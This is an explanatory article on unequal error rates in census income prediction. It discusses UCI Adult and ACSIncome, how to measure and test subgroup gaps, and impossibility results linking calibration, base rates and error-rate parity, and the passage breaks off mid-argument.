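# Unequal error rates in census income prediction: telling a model's fault from real income inequality

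## Two explanations for a subgroup gap, and the census data used to study them

Predicting income from census records is a standard test problem in research on fairness in machine learning. A model uses a person's age, schooling, occupation and a few similar facts to predict whether that person earns more than some threshold, usually $50,000 a year. The task often stands in for a decision about people. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for instance, treats an income above $50,000 as if it meant that a job applicant had advanced to the next round.

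Such models usually make errors at different rates for different demographic groups. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees added together, each correcting the ones before it) on about 1.6 million records of American workers from 2018. The model correctly identified 66.5% of the white people who earned above $50,000, but only 51.7% of the Black people who did. A lender who relied on these predictions would wrongly refuse nearly half of the Black applicants with a high income and about a third of the white ones.

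A difference like this between two groups, here 14.8 percentage points, is called a subgroup gap, and it has two broad explanations. One is that the model may have learned the pattern of Black workers' incomes badly, in which case a better model could close some of the gap. The other is that the incomes themselves differ. When fewer people in a group earn above $50,000, a larger share of those who do will tend to have jobs or qualifications that usually come with lower incomes. A predictor that uses the evidence correctly will give these people low scores and wrongly classify them as earning $50,000 or less. Both explanations can be true at once, and probably often are.

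Ding and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, that the gap persists mainly because the data reflect lasting social inequality. They may well be right, but their main evidence is that the gap did not shrink in a much larger and newer dataset. That counts against a general shortage of records as the cause, but it does not rule out other faults in the model, and the two percentages alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

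### Two ways to get it wrong

One mistake is to treat real income inequality as a fault in the model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that models that perform as well as possible for every group do not in general perform equally well across groups, even with unlimited and representative data. Someone who takes the gap as proof of a defect may spend months retraining a model that can barely be improved, or may force the error rates to be equal. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, explains that forcing them to be equal makes the predictor perform worse for some groups than it could. The chapter also gives a counterargument with some merit, that error rates by group show who bears the burden of the mistakes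 and that publishing them gives an organisation a reason to collect better data.

The opposite mistake is to excuse model failure as inequality. Income inequality is real and large, so it can be used to explain any gap, including one caused by a badly chosen model. An analyst who has already accepted that explanation will not look for other causes. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, argue that differences in accuracy between groups often come from small or skewed samples or from unmeasured variables, and that collecting more data can reduce these differences without making predictions worse for anyone.

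Three things blur the line between the two explanations: the label, the features and the number of records.

The label is the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. People choose how to define it, and two datasets from the same family use different definitions. UCI Adult, the older of the two main datasets described below, uses adjusted gross income, a tax measure of income after certain deductions. Its sister dataset uses total personal income, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000) page warns that the two labels may behave differently for that reason. The size of the gap also depends on where the income threshold is set.

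The features are the facts the model gets about each person. If they separate high earners from low earners less cleanly in one group, even the best possible predictor, one that uses the true probability of a high income for every combination of feature values, will make more mistakes in that group. Those extra mistakes happen because some relevant facts are missing from the data. They don't come from poor training, and the group's lower pay isn't quite the cause either.

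The group with lower incomes often also has fewer records. *Retiring Adult* introduced a dataset that researchers call ACSIncome, and *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) counts 121,006 white and 8,557 Black people in the dataset's California portion, with mean incomes of $70,039 and $50,985. Either explanation could therefore account for a gap in error rates between these two groups. The Black group may have too few records, or too few high earners among them, for a model to learn its pattern well, and its members also earn less on average.

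### UCI Adult

Through the 2010s, much of this research used one dataset, UCI Adult, named after the University of California, Irvine, whose online repository hosts it. Barry Becker extracted the records, and he and Ronny Kohavi donated them in 1996. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page, Becker kept people over 16 who had an adjusted gross income above $100 and worked at least some hours each week, which left 48,842 records.

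The dataset's page gives the source only as the 1994 Census database, without naming the survey. Ding and colleagues traced the data to the annual income supplement of the 1994 Current Population Survey, a monthly Census Bureau survey of about 60,000 households. They did this by matching the file's columns one at a time against more than 400 candidate variables. They found exact matches for 13 of the 15 columns and rebuilt a slightly larger version with 49,531 rows. Their version keeps each person's income in dollars, so researchers can change the income threshold, which the original file does not allow.

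Each record has fourteen features: age, type of employer, education (as a category and again as a number), marital status, occupation, relationship to others in the household, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours, country of origin, and a survey weight. The Census Bureau computes the weight so that the sample as a whole can represent the country, not to describe the person.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* reports that women make up 33.2% of the records and non-white people 14.5%. Among men, 30.4% earn above $50,000, compared with 10.9% of women. The rate is 25.4% for white people and 15.3% for non-white people. The whole file therefore has fewer than 1,800 high-earning women for both training a model and testing how well it identifies them.

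### ACSIncome

Ding and colleagues built ACSIncome as a replacement. It draws on the American Community Survey. The Census Bureau sends this survey to about 3.5 million households a year, and federal law requires them to answer. The filters resemble Becker's and keep people over 16 who usually worked at least one hour a week in the past year and had an income of at least $100. For 2018, that gives 1,664,500 people across the fifty states and Puerto Rico.

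There are ten features: age, class of worker, education, marital status, occupation, place of birth, relationship to the household's reference person, usual weekly hours, sex and race. Some are much more detailed than in UCI Adult. The documentation of Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for fairness testing, reports over 500 occupation categories, compared with fourteen in UCI Adult. The survey also records which state a person lives in, but the model does not get this information, so a nurse in Mississippi and a nurse in California can have identical features. The label is whether total personal income is above $50,000, a threshold that Ding and colleagues kept to make the dataset comparable with the old one.

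A model that always answers "no" is right for 63.1% of these people, because 36.9% earn above the threshold. Logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weighted score, reaches 77.1%, and gradient-boosted trees reach 79.7%. So a strong standard method with more than a million records to learn from still gets about one person in five wrong. (The 14.8-point gap comes from a separate run with different settings, in which the trees reached 80.8%.)

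Any diagnosis of a gap depends on how the researcher defines the groups. In California, white people are about 62% of the 195,665 records if the survey's race question alone defines the group, but 42.5% in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), which counts Hispanic people separately. Errors in processing the data can also go unnoticed. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* at first attached incomes to the wrong people, because the software renumbers the rows when it filters them. The error would have made any computed gap worthless, and it came to light only because income showed almost no correlation with education or hours worked.

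Ding and colleagues offer ACSIncome for testing and comparing methods, which they distinguish from measuring inequality. The filters drop everyone without paid work, and the raw rows do not represent the population unless an analyst applies the survey weights. The share of high earners among Black people in the file is therefore suitable for examining a model trained on that file, but it should not be taken as the share in the United States.

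### The measures, on a small example

In an invented dataset with two groups of 1,000 people, a model gives each person either a 70% or a 10% chance of earning above the threshold. It predicts "above" for anyone with a chance over 50%.

| Group | Score | Prediction | Really earn above | Really earn below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | above | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| A | 10% | below | 50 | 450 | 500 |
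| B | 70% | above | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| B | 10% | below | 70 | 630 | 700 |

The **base rate** is the share of a group whose true answer is "yes". Group A has 400 high earners in 1,000, a base rate of 40%. Group B has 280, or 28%.

The **true positive rate**, which the opening case compared, is the share of actual high earners whom the model predicts to be high earners: 350 of 400 in group A (87.5%) and 210 of 280 in group B (75%). The false negative rate is one minus this, so the model misses 12.5% of A's high earners and 25% of B's.

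The **false positive rate** is the share of people below the threshold whom the model places above it. It is 25% in group A (150 of 600) and 12.5% in group B (90 of 720).

The **demographic parity gap** is the difference between groups in the share predicted to earn above the threshold, regardless of what people actually earn. Here it is 50% minus 30%, or 20 points. Even a perfect model would have a gap of 12 points on these groups, the difference between their base rates. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online teaching text, notes that a perfect classifier must fail demographic parity whenever base rates differ. On the California data, *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* reports that gradient-boosted trees have a gap of 35.33 points between the most and least favoured of five racial and ethnic groups.

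**Calibration within groups** means that the scores are accurate as probabilities in each group separately. Among people with a score of 70%, 350 of 500 in group A and 210 of 300 in group B earn above the threshold, so the actual rate is 70% in both groups. The 10% scores are also accurate in both groups.

So the scores are equally reliable for both groups, but the model still misses B's high earners twice as often. Overall accuracy is again higher for B, at 84% compared with 80% for A. Whenever base rates differ, a calibrated model cannot have equal error rates in both groups unless it makes no mistakes.

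Calibration is also fairly easy to get. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a random forest, another model made of many decision trees, on income data from California, Texas and Florida. Its scores came out close to calibrated for white, Black and Asian people and for men and women, without any special effort. But a calibrated model can still predict poorly. If a model gave everyone in group B a score of 28%, the group's actual share of high earners, it would be perfectly calibrated for B but would not identify any of B's high earners. Pfohl and colleagues explain that poor calibration proves a model falls short of the best possible predictor, but good calibration does not prove that it is the best.

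### What "bias" means

People who discuss these gaps often misunderstand one another because they use "bias" to mean different things. *Five views on the foundations of data science* suggests that it has become the most useless word in the field. At least three of its meanings matter here.

In everyday speech, bias means unfairness, as when a model treats a group worse than it should. It can also mean that a sample does not match the population, as when a survey reaches too few people of one group. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) calls this statistical bias and includes measurement error in it. The paper distinguishes it from societal bias, meaning objectionable social arrangements that the data record accurately. Its example is crime data, which would still reflect injustice even if crime were measured perfectly and the data were statistically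 unbiased. Similarly, if employers underpay a group, an accurate survey will record the underpayment and an accurate model will reproduce it. Finding that a gap comes from real incomes therefore rules out one fault in the model, but does not settle whether anyone should use its predictions to decide who gets a loan.

The third meaning belongs to statisticians, for whom bias is a kind of error in a model and carries no moral charge. "Fit error" is a safer name for it. It is one of three kinds of error that Chen and colleagues separate when they compare groups:

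- Irreducible error is what even the best possible predictor gets wrong with the given features; the technical literature calls it noise.
- Fit error is what remains with unlimited data because the type of model cannot represent the pattern, as when a straight line has to follow a curve.
- Sampling variance is error that arises because the model learned from one limited sample and would have come out differently on another.

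The term "irreducible" is slightly misleading, because the error is irreducible only for a fixed set of features. If two nurses with identical records earn different amounts because they live in different states, adding state to the data lets a model reduce that error.

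## Measure the gap and check that it is not an accident of the test

Before looking for the cause of a gap, an analyst has to know how large it is and how reliable that figure is. This requires stating the measure, the two groups compared, the people included in the test, and how much the result could change with a different sample. Omitting any of these can reverse the conclusion, as happened in two versions of a teaching exercise from Google.

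### Accuracy and the constant answer

The exercise comes from a self-study course that Zaldivar (2018) announced on Google's developer blog in *Introduction to Fairness in Machine Learning*. Students train a model on UCI Adult and compare how well it does for women and men. In a later version, Google's *Introduction to Fairness in ML* (2020), the model is a small neural network that gets six facts about each person: type of employer, education, age group, relationship to the household, country of origin and occupation. The network does not get the person's sex, and students use it only to split the results.

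The network classifies 91.4% of women and 79.2% of men correctly, so Google concludes that it performs better for women. Google also suspects overfitting, meaning that the network has learned its training records too closely to do well on new ones. Google thinks the overfitting is worst for women because so few women in the data earn above $50,000.

In UCI Adult, 10.9% of the women and 30.4% of the men earn above $50,000, so a model that always predicts "no" is right for 89.1% of women and 69.6% of men. The network's accuracy is a little over 2 points higher than this baseline for women and nearly 10 points higher for men. It removes about a fifth of the baseline's errors for women and about a third for men. By this comparison, it has learned less about women's incomes than about men's.

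Accuracy becomes less informative as high incomes become rarer. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports that 2.5% of women and 10.0% of men have high incomes in Census-Income (KDD), the sister dataset of UCI Adult. A model that predicted a low income for everyone in that dataset would be 97.5% accurate for women but would miss all 3,711 women with high incomes.

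An earlier version of Google's exercise, which the site notebook.community hosts, gives the opposite verdict, that the model performs better for men. Its network was larger and did get the person's sex. On people held back from training, it found 48.0% of the high-earning men and 37.2% of the high-earning women. When it predicted a high income, it was right 74.9% of the time for men and 67.9% for women. Combining these rates with the share of high earners in the full dataset gives roughly this result for 1,000 women and 1,000 men:

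| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Really earn above $50,000 | 109 | 304 |
| High earners the model finds | 41 | 146 |
| High earners the model misses | 68 | 158 |
| Lower earners it wrongly places above | 19 | 49 |
| True positive rate | 37% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 7% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 79% |

The accuracies in the last row are almost exactly those of the 2020 network. The two versions probably describe much the same behaviour, and their conclusions differ mainly because one reports accuracy and the other the true positive rate.

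Which measure to use depends on whom the mistake harms. For high earners who apply for a loan, the true positive rate matters most, and here it is lower for women. The false positive rate matters more to someone worried about lending to people who cannot repay. It is about three times as high for men, so men with lower incomes benefit from a mistake more often.

The 2020 version also reports AUC, which is 0.909 for women and 0.855 for men. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen high earner a higher score than a randomly chosen lower earner from the same group. It ignores the cutoff, the score above which the model predicts a high income. A model can therefore have a high AUC for women and still have a low true positive rate for them, because it can give most high-earning women a score below 50%. This happens partly because high incomes are rarer among women.

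### Check which people are in the test

The 2020 exercise probably also has a bug in its code. The code saves the training and test files under the same name, and according to TensorFlow's documentation, *tf.keras.utils.get_file* skips the download if the file is already on the machine. The test file would then never be downloaded, and the network would be tested on the same people it was trained on.

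The counts also suggest that the scores come from the training file. Google reports 479 women and 3,822 men correctly identified as high earners, 4,301 in all. According to UCI's notes on the data, the standard test file has 16,281 people, of whom about 24% earn above $50,000. That is fewer than 4,000 high earners, so no model could have found 4,301. If the scores do come from the training file, they are no evidence of overfitting, which is a difference between results on training records and on new ones. Too few high-earning women may still be a problem, but that needs a separate test.

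Dropping people with missing entries also makes the test population slightly richer than the full dataset. Le Quy and colleagues found 3,620 such records in UCI Adult, 7.4% of the total. Many researchers delete them, others keep them, and some do not explain what they did. According to UCI's notes, high earners make up 23.93% of the dataset with these people and 24.78% without them, which implies that only about 13% of the deleted people have high incomes.

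Le Quy and colleagues also note that researchers typically reduce race in UCI Adult to white and non-white. A gap measured that way could hide quite different gaps for Black and Asian workers.

### Put an interval around the gap

A gap is an estimate from one sample of people, and another sample would give a different number. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) reviews several studies of this problem, including one by Barrainkua and colleagues (2023), who found that ordinary sampling variation can reverse a conclusion about fairness. The paper also criticizes most methods for only measuring the uncertainty, without helping anyone decide whether to act, wait or collect more data.

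For a gap in true positive rates, the uncertainty depends on the number of high earners in the test, because lower earners do not enter the calculation. Suppose the model finds a share *a* of the *A* high earners in one group and a share *b* of the *B* high earners in the other. The variance formulas in Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, then give the standard error of the gap, its typical error from sampling:

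standard error = √( *a*(1 − *a*)/*A* + *b*(1 − *b*)/*B* )

The measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval. If many analysts drew their own samples and calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

The earlier Google network had a gap of 10.8 points (48.0% against 37.2%). The standard test file has roughly 590 high-earning women and 3,300 high-earning men, so the standard error is √(0.234/590 + 0.250/3,300), or about 2.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.5 to 15 points. More than four fifths of the variance comes from the women, who are only about 15% of the high earners, so adding men to the test would barely narrow the interval.

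If the smaller group had only 50 high earners and everything else stayed the same, the interval would run from about −3 to 24 points. The same 10.8-point gap could reflect no difference or a very large one.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 14.8-point gap between white and Black workers that Ding and colleagues found in their national data. Even if their test had included only 1,000 high-earning Black people, the margin of error would have been about 3 points.

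The formula is unreliable for very small counts. If a model finds five high earners out of five, the formula gives an error of zero, while the Wilson interval, a standard correction, gives a range from 57% to 100%. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing subgroups, uses Wilson intervals for such measures, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) develops tests that adapt to the size of the group. In another teaching example, from medicine, Google reports that a model found tumours in only 6 of the 11 male patients who had one, a rate of 54.5%. The Wilson interval for that rate runs from 28% to 79%, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

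### How many people the test needs

An analyst who can still choose how much data to collect should first work out the sample size needed. Singh and colleagues did this for an income model trained on American Community Survey data, again with a $50,000 threshold. Of the 38,869 people in the data, 2,562 were Black. The model predicted a high income for 44.0% of white people and 34.8% of Black people, a demographic parity gap of about 9 points.

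Their calculation fixes two risks. If there is really no gap, the test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time, and if the gap is really 9 points, the test should detect it 80% of the time. The required number of people is

*n* = ( (1.96 + 0.84) × (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / gap )²

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the measure in the two groups, here 0.476 and 0.496. The answer is about 855 people for both groups together, split almost equally between them.

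A plain random sample would not be split equally. If 6.6% of it were Black, as in these data, the general formula gives a total of about 3,400 people, about 220 of them Black. Deliberately sampling more Black people would cut the total to a quarter of that.

Other measures need more data. Singh and colleagues calculate that 1,379 people are needed for the 11-point gap in true positive rates (79% for white and 68% for Black people), because only high earners count toward these rates. They calculate that 6,540 are needed for a 3-point gap in the share of lower earners whom the model classifies correctly. They offer these figures as an illustration and warn against using them directly.

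In their example, Singh and colleagues put the gap they had already observed into the formula. An analyst planning a test should instead use the smallest gap that would matter. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a demographic parity gap of 5 points instead of 9.3 would take nearly 3,000 people rather than 855.

By the same arithmetic, with 50 high earners in the smaller group, as in the example above, the test would detect a gap in true positive rates 80% of the time only if the gap were at least about 19 percentage points. A result of "no significant gap" therefore gives almost no information about fairness. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which also uses American Community Survey data, recommends calling such a group "unresolved" and reporting its raw gap, its size, the interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected.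 If there is reason to suspect harm in a group this small, the paper advises looking at other evidence, such as the features the procedure uses and its documented practice.

As a further safeguard, Singh and colleagues suggest that organisations testing their own models reverse the usual test. The usual test assumes the model is fair and looks for evidence against it, so an unfair model is more likely to pass when the sample is small. In the reversed test, the organisation must show that the gap is small, which is harder with too little data.

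### The largest of many gaps

UCI Adult's two sexes and five racial categories combine into ten groups, and adding age bands soon makes dozens. With this many groups, the measured gap between the highest and lowest true positive rates is too large on average, because the group with the lowest measured rate usually has both a low underlying rate and bad luck in the sample.

Suppose a model finds exactly 60% of high earners in every group in the long run. The table gives the average gap between the best and worst groups that a test would still show.

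| Number of groups | 50 high earners in each | 500 high earners in each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 points | 2 points |
| 5 | 16 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 21 points | 7 points |
| 20 | 26 points | 8 points |

With ten groups of 50 high earners each, a model with no real gap would typically appear to have a 21-point gap. Ordinary significance tests do not help if the analyst picks the pair of groups with the largest gap and then tests that pair on the same records. In this example, that test would give a significant result more than half the time.

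Real groups differ in size, and the smallest ones produce the most extreme results in both directions. *meval* lets the user set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes to combine. A minimum helps, but the remaining estimates can still be imprecise. With 30 high earners and a true positive rate of 60%, the uncertainty is about 17 points either way. *meval* also ranks groups by both the size of the gap and its statistical significance. The ranking is useful for choosing which groups to investigate, but it is subject to the same selection effect.

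The simplest remedy is to choose the worst pair on one half of the test records and measure its gap on the other half. This leaves fewer records for each step, and the smallest groups may have too few to split. Analysts can instead correct for the number of comparisons. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* describes a method by Cherian and Candès (2023) that resamples the data repeatedly to produce guarantees that hold for all groups at once. Analysts who chose a group before seeing any results, for instance because of a known history of discrimination, do not need the correction for that one comparison.

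### The same model on different hardware

Even with the same model and test people, the verdict can change with the computer, because different chips and settings round numbers differently. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) tested whether this affects fairness audits. They kept each trained model, the test records and the cutoff the same and changed how the computer did the arithmetic. Their four tasks included ACSIncome for California, with 39,133 people in the test set, and their models ranged from logistic regression to two language models used as classifiers. An audit passed if the gap was no more than 5 points.

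Changes in rounding alone made almost no difference. A fast setting on Nvidia chips changed 41 of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions on one chip and 39 on another, all for people whose scores were very close to the cutoff. No verdict changed in the tests Zhang and Chu had planned, but one changed when they applied the survey weights, because the language model's demographic parity gap between women and men on ACSIncome rose from 4.999 points, just under the 5-point limit, to 5.01 on one chip and 5.03 on the other.

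Companies often run models with much less precise numbers to save money, and this had larger effects. Storing and computing with 8-bit numbers changed 976 of the smaller language model's ACSIncome decisions, about 2.5%. Across the models and tasks in the main comparison, these cheaper configurations changed 6 of the 17 pass-fail verdicts whose confidence interval included the 5-point limit, and none of the other 43. Zhang and Chu sorted the verdicts this way only after seeing the results, and at a different cutoff one change breaks the pattern. Even so, nearly every verdict that depended on the hardware was one the sample had not settled.

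A model's gap can shrink because the model selects more people. On a task of predicting who has a job, the larger language model's demographic parity gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points when it used 8-bit numbers, so it passed an audit it had previously failed. But it also predicted employment for 54% of people instead of 45%. When Zhang and Chu made it select the same number of people as before, the gap was 5.4 points and it failed again.

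Other choices affected the verdicts as much as the choice of chip did, or more. Retraining one neural network from a different random starting point changed 6 of its 60 verdicts, and applying survey weights changed 4 of 96 verdicts on the census tasks. An analyst with time for only one extra run should probably retrain the model from a new starting point rather than run it on another chip.

### Checklist for this step

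- Before looking at results, write down the measure, the groups, the cutoff and the income threshold, with a sentence on who bears the cost of the mistake being measured.
- Check that the test people were not in the training file. Comparing the number of high earners with the published total takes a minute.
- Put the accuracy of always answering "no" beside every accuracy, separately for each group.
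- Report the number of high earners in each group and a 95% interval for the gap, with a Wilson interval for any rate that rests on a few dozen people or fewer.
- Say how many groups you compared, and re-measure the largest gap on records that played no part in choosing it.
- If the interval includes both zero and a gap that would matter, call the result unresolved and collect more records before looking for a cause.
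- Record the software, hardware, numerical precision and survey weights, and retrain at least once if the verdict is close to a limit.

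## Work out how large a gap unequal incomes alone would produce

After measuring a gap and ruling out chance, an analyst still does not know how much of the gap would remain even with the best possible predictor. The analyst can calculate this exactly for a small invented society in which the true probabilities are known.

### A faultless model with a 37-point gap

Suppose there are three tiers of jobs. In the bottom tier 10% of workers earn above the income threshold, in the middle tier 40%, and in the top tier 80%. These shares are the same for two groups, A and B, which differ only in the jobs they hold. Each group has 1,000 people.

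| Job tier | Share earning above | Group A: people | of whom high earners | Group B: people | of whom high earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 10% | 300 | 30 | 600 | 60 |
| Middle | 40% | 300 | 120 | 300 | 120 |
| Top | 80% | 400 | 320 | 100 | 80 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 470 | 1,000 | 260 |

The model uses only each person's tier and the three percentages. To get the highest possible accuracy, it predicts "above" for anyone whose chance exceeds 50%, which here means only top-tier workers. The last row of the next table gives the model's precision, the share of its "above" predictions that are correct.

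| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47% | 26% |
| True positive rate | 68% (320 of 470) | 31% (80 of 260) |
| False positive rate | 15% (80 of 530) | 3% (20 of 740) |
| Accuracy | 77% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% (320 of 400) | 80% (80 of 100) |

The gap in true positive rates is 37 points, about two and a half times the 14.8 points that Ding and colleagues found between white and Black workers. The model has no data on group membership and gives everyone in the same tier the same prediction. Its error rates differ between the groups because most of group B's high earners work in the middle and bottom tiers, where most of their colleagues earn less. Within any one tier, errors are equally common in both groups, which is why analysts also compare people whose recorded characteristics are similar.

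More records or a more complex model would change nothing here, because the model already has the true percentages. Only a new feature that picks out the high earners in the middle tier could help.

### Why the false positive rates must differ

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives an equation that connects the numbers in the table. It holds for any yes-or-no prediction and can be derived by counting alone.

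Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. It has *pN* high earners and (1 − *p*)*N* lower earners. Write TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The model then makes TPR × *pN* correct "above" predictions and FPR × (1 − *p*)*N* wrong ones. By the definition of precision, the ratio of wrong to correct ones is (1 − precision) / precision. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives

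FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

For group A this is 0.47/0.53 × 0.20/0.80 × 0.681 = 0.151, and for group B it is 0.26/0.74 × 0.20/0.80 × 0.308 = 0.027. Both match the table.

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, only the first factor differs between them. The groups then cannot have both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, unless the model's "above" predictions are all correct or all wrong.

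Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score marked Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a high-risk mark was equally reliable for both groups. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so if high-risk marks had equal precision for both groups, as Northpointe claimed, the error rates had to differ.

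If Google's earlier network had the same precision and true positive rate for women as for men, the equation would still put the false positive rate at about 2% for women and 7% for men. The different base rates therefore account for nearly all of the network's gap in false positive rates. They do not account for its gap in true positive rates in the same way, because the equation holds for any true positive rate. That rate, the share of high earners the model finds, depends on how people are spread across the scores.

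### The impossibility result and its exceptions

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. For income prediction, their three conditions are:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- High earners get the same average score in both groups.
- Lower earners get the same average score in both groups.

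They showed that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction. The result holds whether software or a person assigns the scores.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof, which in essence runs as follows. Let *H* be the average score of high earners and *L* the average score of lower earners, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so *p* = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*L* in each group. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

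*p*_A − *p*_B = (*p*_A − *p*_B) × (*H* − *L*)

If the base rates differ, *H* − *L* must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every high earner must have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

The three-tier model is calibrated and so fails the other two conditions. It gives high earners an average score of 65% in group A and 45% in group B, and lower earners an average of 31% in group A and 19% in group B.

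Neither exception helps much with census data, where prediction is far from perfect and the base rates of women and men, or of Black and white workers, are far from equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the data come close to one of the exceptions.

Equal base rates make equal error rates possible, for instance if the model gives everyone the same useless score, but they don't guarantee them. Suppose a group C has 100 people in the bottom tier, 650 in the middle and 250 in the top. Its base rate is 47%, the same as group A's, but the model finds only 200 of its 470 high earners, or 43%, compared with 68% in group A.

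Matsui Smola and Smola also show that, for a yes-or-no prediction, the demographic parity gap plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps must be at least the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR), using either group's rates. In UCI Adult, the base rates of men and women differ by 19.5 points, and Google's earlier network had a TPR − FPR of about 41 points for men. The minimum total is therefore about 8 points, while the network's actual total was about 24.

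The other 16 points are not evidence of a fault in the network, because the three-tier model is faultless and has a total of 67 points, while the same calculation gives it a minimum of only 11. The minimum is useful for rejecting a demand that no informative model could meet, but it is a poor estimate of the gap a good model would have.

### Error rates depend on where people stand relative to the cutoff

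*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains these gaps by how true probabilities are distributed in each group. Once the features, the label and the cutoff are fixed, that distribution determines every error rate of the best possible predictor.

The model is most often wrong about people whose probabilities are close to the cutoff. The three-tier model is wrong about 10% of bottom-tier workers, 20% of top-tier workers and 40% of middle-tier workers. Because 65% of group C is in the middle tier, the model's accuracy is 68% for C, compared with 77% for A, although the two groups have the same base rate.

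Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a decision-maker holds two groups to the same standard depends on how it treats the people right at the cutoff, who are at the margin. Error rates are averages over everyone, including people far from the cutoff, so they can differ between groups even when the standard is the same.

They can also change when the model's decisions stay the same. Suppose the survey's filters admitted another 500 people from group A, all in the bottom tier and 50 of them high earners. The model would predict "below" for all of them and treat everyone else as before. Group A's false positive rate would fall from 15% to 8%, because the same number of false positives would be divided by more lower earners, and its true positive rate would fall from 68% to 62%. An analyst comparing the two datasets might think the model had changed.

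Moving the cutoff does not remove the gap. If the model predicted "above" for anyone with a chance over 30%, it would include the middle tier and identify 94% of A's high earners and 77% of B's. The false positive rates would be 49% and 27%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a simulation of 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. The scores were calibrated by construction, yet the gap in error rates remained at every shared cutoff.

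At the 30% cutoff, precision also differs, at 63% for A and 50% for B, even though the scores are still calibrated. This difference can mislead a common test for discrimination, the "outcome test", which *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) traces to the economist Gary Becker. He proposed comparing how often decisions succeed in each group. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the lender has apparently approved only exceptionally good minority applicants. By this test, the model would seem stricter with group A, although both groups face the same cutoff. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) used data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that outcome tests can be misleading in practice for this reason.

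Equal precision usually requires a separate adjustment. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) applies one to California income data, with women and men as the groups, and the adjustment lowers accuracy from 81.90% to 81.67%.

### Does a higher error rate mean worse information?

A group can have a higher false positive rate even when the features are about as predictive for it as for other groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel tested this on the Broward County data with a model that predicts arrests for violent offences. The false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants, but the model ranked people about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the scores for Black defendants worse by blending people of low and high risk together. The false positive rates became equal only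 when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

They use this result to dispute the argument that requiring equal error rates would push organisations to collect better data, since here an organisation could equalise the rates by using its data less well. I think their objection is strong for false positive rates and weaker for true positive rates. If a new feature identified every high earner in the middle tier of the example, the model would find 94% of A's high earners and 77% of B's. The gap would shrink from 37 points to 17, and nobody would be worse off. This does not settle whether anyone should force the rates to be equal.

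### Why ordinary training gives calibration and not equal error rates

A real model has to learn the true probabilities, which the three-tier model is given. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) explains why ordinary training, which aims only for a small average error, tends to produce calibrated scores for each group.

Suppose that only 20% of women with a score of 30% earn above the threshold. Lowering their scores to 20% would reduce the model's average error, so training tends to lower them if the features let the model tell these women apart from men with the same score. Training doesn't similarly tend to make the true positive rates equal, because that would usually increase the average error.

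Liu and colleagues turn this into a bound. The excess error is the model's average squared error minus that of the best possible predictor, which here also knows each person's group. The average calibration gap is at most 4 × √(excess error), so if the excess is 0.0001, the gap is at most 4 percentage points.

They also prove a bound in the other direction. For the best possible predictor, the average scores of high earners and of lower earners must differ between groups by at least

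(share of the variation in the label that the features cannot explain) × (average distance of the groups' base rates from the overall base rate)

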